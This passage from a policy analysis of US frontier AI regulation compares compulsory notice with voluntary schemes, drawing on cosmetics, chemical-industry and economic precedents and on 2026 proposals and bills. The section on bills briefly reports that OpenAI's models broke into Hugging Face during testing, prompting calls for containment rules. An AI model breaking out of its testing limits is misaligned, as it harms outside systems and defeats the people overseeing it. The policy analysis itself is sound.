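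President Trump worried about delay when he cancelled the signing of the May draft, as did OpenAI when it objected to making the GPT-5.6 process permanent. A notification letter takes days to write and can go out while engineers finish the model. A 30-day waiting period causes no delay if Alder knows its launch date a month ahead, but it would hurt a company that decides on Monday to launch on Friday. Requiring approval is worse because nobody knows when it will come.

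Frequent updates are a harder case. If every small improvement to Heron started a new 30-day wait, Alder would save them up and release them together, which would delay security fixes as well. OpenAI therefore wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation.

**Weak government capacity.** OpenAI supports compulsory evaluation but holds a version of this objection. It would first build up CAISI's staff, computing power and authority, then introduce the duty once the office could handle it. Notice needs much less preparation than evaluation. If five developers each release a major model every 56 days, officials receive about 33 letters a year. A handful of people could read those carefully, but evaluating 33 models properly would need a far larger office.

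OpenAI's blueprint would also let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline. That protects companies from a slow agency, but it makes the law's effectiveness depend on the agency's budget. If CAISI could finish only 20 of the 33 evaluations in time, 13 models would reach the public without one, probably including some of the most complicated. The blueprint also doesn't define how much capacity CAISI would need before the duty began, so underfunding could postpone it indefinitely.

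**Advantage to incumbents.** Smaller developers and open-source companies worry that rules favour the firms that can afford to follow them. If secure arrangements for sharing a model cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 4% for one with $50 million. A law can exempt small companies, but an exemption based on revenue would miss a start-up that trained a model like Heron. Requiring only notice avoids most of this dilemma, because a letter is cheap enough to require from every developer whose model passes a threshold for hacking ability.

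The secret voluntary framework already favours incumbents, as Stan argued, whereas every company could read a statute.

Developers may be less candid under a legal duty than when they volunteer information. They may let their lawyers write the minimum or, as Kolt and colleagues feared, test less thoroughly. Ball and Frazier add that companies will stop cooperating if officials leak what they are told. They want CISA to treat information about models as carefully as it treats reports of software flaws from private researchers.

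Aviation avoids much of this problem by combining compulsory reports with protected voluntary ones. American airlines must report accidents, and since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system to which pilots and others can report near misses. Regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations reported there. A law on AI could similarly require a few facts (the model's existence, release date and main test results) and protect anything else a developer volunteers. Alder would have to disclose that Heron finds unknown flaws, but could discuss its doubts about the safeguards without creating evidence that a plaintiff could later use. Only legislation can offer that protection, so on this point a statute might increase candour.

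**Foreign and open-weight rivals.** President Trump's objection to the May draft assumes that it would burden American developers but not their Chinese competitors. Sending the government a letter is too small a burden to change whether American or Chinese developers lead. A law could also cover any company that sells a model in the United States, as the European Union's law does for models sold there, although it couldn't stop Americans from downloading weights published abroad.

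The objection is much stronger against requiring approval than against requiring notice. If officials blocked Heron and a Chinese company published an equally good open-weight model six months later, American hospitals would have lost a defensive tool in exchange for a six-month delay. The delay could still be worthwhile if the hospitals used it to patch their systems. American open-weight models are a reason to make notice compulsory, because officials would get a warning that the August framework doesn't include.

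### Why companies volunteer before a law exists

In 1998 the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli published a model of voluntary environmental agreements. A regulator offers a company an agreement to cut pollution. If the company refuses, legislators may pass a law, which would cost it more. The company accepts if the agreement costs less than the cost of the law multiplied by the probability that it passes.

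A slightly more general version allows for a law that might pass even if the company cooperates. Say joining a notice scheme costs Alder 20 and a compulsory law would cost it 60 more, whether or not it had joined. Alder then gains by joining only if

(chance of a law if it refuses − chance if it joins) × 60 > 20.

So Alder joins only when it thinks that refusing raises the chance of a law by more than one third.

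| Chance of a law if Alder joins | Chance if it refuses | Expected cost of joining | Expected cost of refusing | Alder's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50% | 20 + 6 = 26 | 30 | Joins |
| 10% | 30% | 20 + 6 = 26 | 18 | Stays out |
| 40% | 60% | 20 + 24 = 44 | 36 | Stays out |

A law is most likely in the last row, yet Alder stays out because its own decision barely affects whether the law passes. Alder's choice depends on how much it thinks joining would reduce the chance of a law.

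The same calculation limits how strict a voluntary scheme can be. If refusal raises the chance of a law by 40 percentage points, officials can ask for commitments that cost up to 24. If it raises the chance by 10 points, the limit is 6, which might cover a letter but not a month of testing. Segerson and Miceli found that voluntary agreements could protect the environment better or worse than legislation would, depending partly on how strong the threat of legislation is and who has the bargaining power. A company with that power can offer just enough to make the regulator prefer the agreement to seeking a law that might not pass.

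When several companies are involved, free-riding is a further problem. Suppose the chance of a law is 60% if none of five developers joins, and each one that joins lowers it by 10 points. If all five join, each has an expected cost of 26 (20 for joining and 6 from a possible law), compared with 36 if none does. But any one of them can leave, save 20, and add only 6 to its expected cost from a law, so each prefers to stay out while the other four join. Segerson and Na Li Dawson showed in 2008 that an agreement can survive even when some companies benefit without taking part.

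Ball and Frazier urge companies to volunteer because they consider a voluntary framework the one "most likely to keep a mandatory one off the table." The companies that signed up in September 2023 stated a different purpose. According to the text published by the White House, they made their commitments to "advance a generative AI legal and policy regime."

To explain 2026, the theory has to replace the threat of a law with the threat of a shutdown. Congress was not close to passing a law that summer, but Commerce could shut down a single company's product. If a shutdown would cost Alder 200 instead of 60, Alder should join whenever refusing raises the chance of one by more than a tenth. A threat aimed at one company also removes its incentive to stay out while others join. So high participation doesn't show that companies fear legislation, and it might fall quickly if a court ruled that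 Commerce can't use export controls in this way.

Not every company wants to avoid a law. OpenAI, for example, asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks. If a federal law cost Alder 60 but removed state duties that cost 45, the net cost would be 15, less than the cost of the voluntary scheme. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while milder ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Companies that volunteer early can therefore shape a later statute as well as delay it, and a law modelled on what they already do costs them little and their less careful rivals more.

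### Cosmetics registration before and after 2022

American cosmetics regulation offers an unusually clean comparison, because a voluntary scheme became compulsory without requiring companies to get approval before selling their products. From the 1970s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) invited cosmetics companies to register their factories and list their products. The Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act of 2022 made both compulsory for most companies.

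The approximate FDA counts are:

| | Voluntary scheme, when it closed in March 2023 | Compulsory scheme, early 2025 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered facilities | 5,200 | 9,500 | 1.8 times |
| Listed products | 35,000 | 590,000 | 17 times |

The number of products per facility rose from about seven to 62. Many companies had evidently registered a factory under the old scheme but left out most of what they sold. The two counts aren't fully comparable, since the voluntary scheme excluded, for example, products used only in salons, but such differences can hardly explain a seventeenfold increase.

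This fits the theory, because for most of five decades cosmetics companies had little reason to think that failing to list a product would lead to a law. The industry's main trade association eventually supported the 2022 act, which overrides some state rules. Similarly, OpenAI now supports a federal law that would override some state rules.

The comparison with AI is poor in several ways. The FDA had to deal with thousands of companies, while only a few develop frontier models. An inspector can buy an unlisted shampoo in a shop, but nobody outside Alder can see Heron before its release. And cosmetics companies can list a new product up to 120 days after they start selling it, so their compliance doesn't show whether companies would give notice before a release. The cosmetics case is still useful because it shows that a scheme can sign up a respectable number of companies while missing most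 of their products. This matters for AI because the published testing agreements don't reveal how many models each developer has submitted.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. In the early years no outsider inspected them, and the association didn't expel anyone for breaking the codes.

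Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in 2000. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on some 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, most of which were not members. They compared each plant's toxic emissions with those of similar-sized plants in the same line of business. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers to begin with, and then improved more slowly than companies that stayed out. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

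Later research found worse effects on pollution but better effects on safety. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. In a separate study, they found that membership cut accidents by roughly two thirds. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own factory, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

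If that explanation is right, voluntary promises should work better for some parts of AI safety than for others. Protecting model weights from theft, like preventing explosions, mostly benefits the company that does it. Giving notice about Heron is closer to cutting pollution, because it mostly benefits hospitals that Alder may never do business with. Promises to give notice would therefore most need outside enforcement.

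Two differences give reason to expect AI companies to do better than chemical companies did. Officials receive the notices, so they know at once when a developer in the scheme launches a major model without telling them, whereas chemical companies mainly reported their progress on the codes to their own association. Five developers are also easier to watch than Responsible Care's well over a hundred members. But researchers could judge Responsible Care only because a 1986 law already made factories report their toxic emissions to the public. No equivalent record exists for notices about AI models, so a study like King and Lenox's would be impossible today.

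### Courses between a promise and a licence

The lightest compulsory option is a statute that requires only a letter. It would specify the trigger, the deadline, the agency and a short list of contents, keep the letter confidential until the model's release, and set a penalty large enough to deter noncompliance. Testing would remain voluntary. Officials would learn about every covered model from companies subject to American law, and could concentrate on persuading the developers of the most worrying models to give them access.

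OpenAI goes further. It advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS, but its blueprint of 2 June 2026 instead proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards, with no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would then have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. If CAISI advised Alder to hold Heron back until hospitals had patched their software, Alder could still release the model, but it would have to disclose the advice. That might restrain a well-known company almost as much as a veto. The published findings would need careful editing to avoid leading criminals to the eleven flaws. Because the duty is tied to public release, the evaluation might come too late for a model that goes to selected partners first.

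The blueprint partly addresses models that stay inside the laboratory. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine developers above certain capability thresholds, including their powerful internal models and their progress toward AI that improves itself. OpenAI's motives are mixed, since the blueprint would also free it from state laws. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the blueprint appeared the week Sam Altman was meeting congressional leaders.

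Congress could also establish CAISI by statute without making notice compulsory. The office exists at the administration's discretion, and the White House could sideline it in June 2026 without asking Congress. A statute could give it a budget and a duty to publish, and set the terms on which it holds companies' models. OpenAI proposes that CAISI's director report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member, and that the office get the quick hiring and competitive pay that the government's semiconductor programme used. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office from the same week, devotes part of its first title to CAISI. A statute wouldn't guarantee funding, but companies could at least expect the same office to exist when their next model is ready.

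Procurement conditions use the government's position as a customer. OpenAI suggests that federal agencies ban frontier systems from government devices unless they have undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and refuse products that depend on unevaluated models in sensitive settings. Alder could then sell an unevaluated Heron to any private hospital on 1 October, but not to hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Such a rule would also cover a Chinese open-weight model that an agency wanted to download. A president can impose many purchasing rules without a new statute, so this is probably the quickest option. It wouldn't affect a developer that doesn't want government business, and for one that depends on it, the condition may feel like a requirement to get approval.

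### Google's supervised industry body

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes the most elaborate middle course, a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) that developers would fund and a federal department would supervise. One model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for American stockbrokers under Securities and Exchange Commission oversight. The FARO's board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. It could pay market salaries, which government offices can't, and its staff could hold security clearances.

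A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. The threshold could initially be 10²⁶ training operations, which would exclude Heron. Google considers compute a poor measure of risk and wants a test of hacking and weapons-related abilities to replace it promptly. Before releasing a materially new model, a member would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risks. Auditors would check its procedures every year. The company could respond to their findings before the report was finalized and sent to the FARO in confidence.

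Google treats notice to the government separately. It says developers "should notify and provide early access" for models that advance the state of the art in sensitive national security areas, as the June order describes. The order is voluntary, so Google's plan apparently leaves notice voluntary too. The attestation goes to the industry body, and Google doesn't say that the body must pass it on to CAISI or the NSA.

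Google's public statements also leave it unclear whether the FARO could stop a release. Google writes that the FARO could "verify" companies' safety and security practices before they launch frontier models in the United States. This would be approval by a private body if companies could not launch until they were verified, but closer to an audit if verification only earned them a good report. The comparison with FINRA implies binding rules, but *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, by Google's president of global affairs (Walker, 2026), describes the audits as voluntary.

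A body that could fine or suspend its members would correct the main fault that King and Lenox found in Responsible Care. But members would pay for it and sit on its board, so the largest developers might write rules that suit themselves. The government's veto is meant to prevent this, but would work only if the supervising department had enough experts to notice such rules.

The idea has influential supporters. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan for a FINRA-style standards body on 14 July. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. The September accord created no such body, and Duball concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

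### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four co-sponsors from both parties. It grew out of their June draft, the Great American AI Act, which also covered incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill overrides less state law than the draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent AI audits, had criticised the draft but called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

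Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes these duties:

- Every frontier developer publishes a report on a new or substantially changed model before or when it deploys the model.
- Developers report critical safety incidents to a federal under secretary.
- Large developers also report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally.
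- The under secretary licenses and oversees independent verification organisations.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, so a report that arrived 30 days late could bring a penalty of $30 million, far more than a single violation of California's SB 53. But according to the summary, a developer must publish its report on a new model by the day of deployment, as in California, and need not notify officials in advance. Alder could publish its report on the morning it gave Heron to the hospitals. Officials might learn of Heron earlier from the reports on internal use, if Alder counted as a large developer and judged the risk catastrophic.

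The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and it was still pending there in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, wanted the committee to amend and vote on it that month. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models during testing (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

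Several senators preferred stronger powers. The blocking power in the Senate draft that Stan described amounts to approval or something close to it. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers put advanced models through an Energy Department evaluation programme before deployment. In mid-September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Senator John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of the three senators' bills.

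By the end of the month, the bipartisan talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiators might not introduce a bill before the November election. Senator Mark Warner then tried to advance his own AI safety bill, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

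Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will then control both chambers after winning November's midterm elections, and expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. President Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. A bill that requires notice but expressly rules out a government approval requirement would be easier for him to sign, since his June order already rejects licensing.
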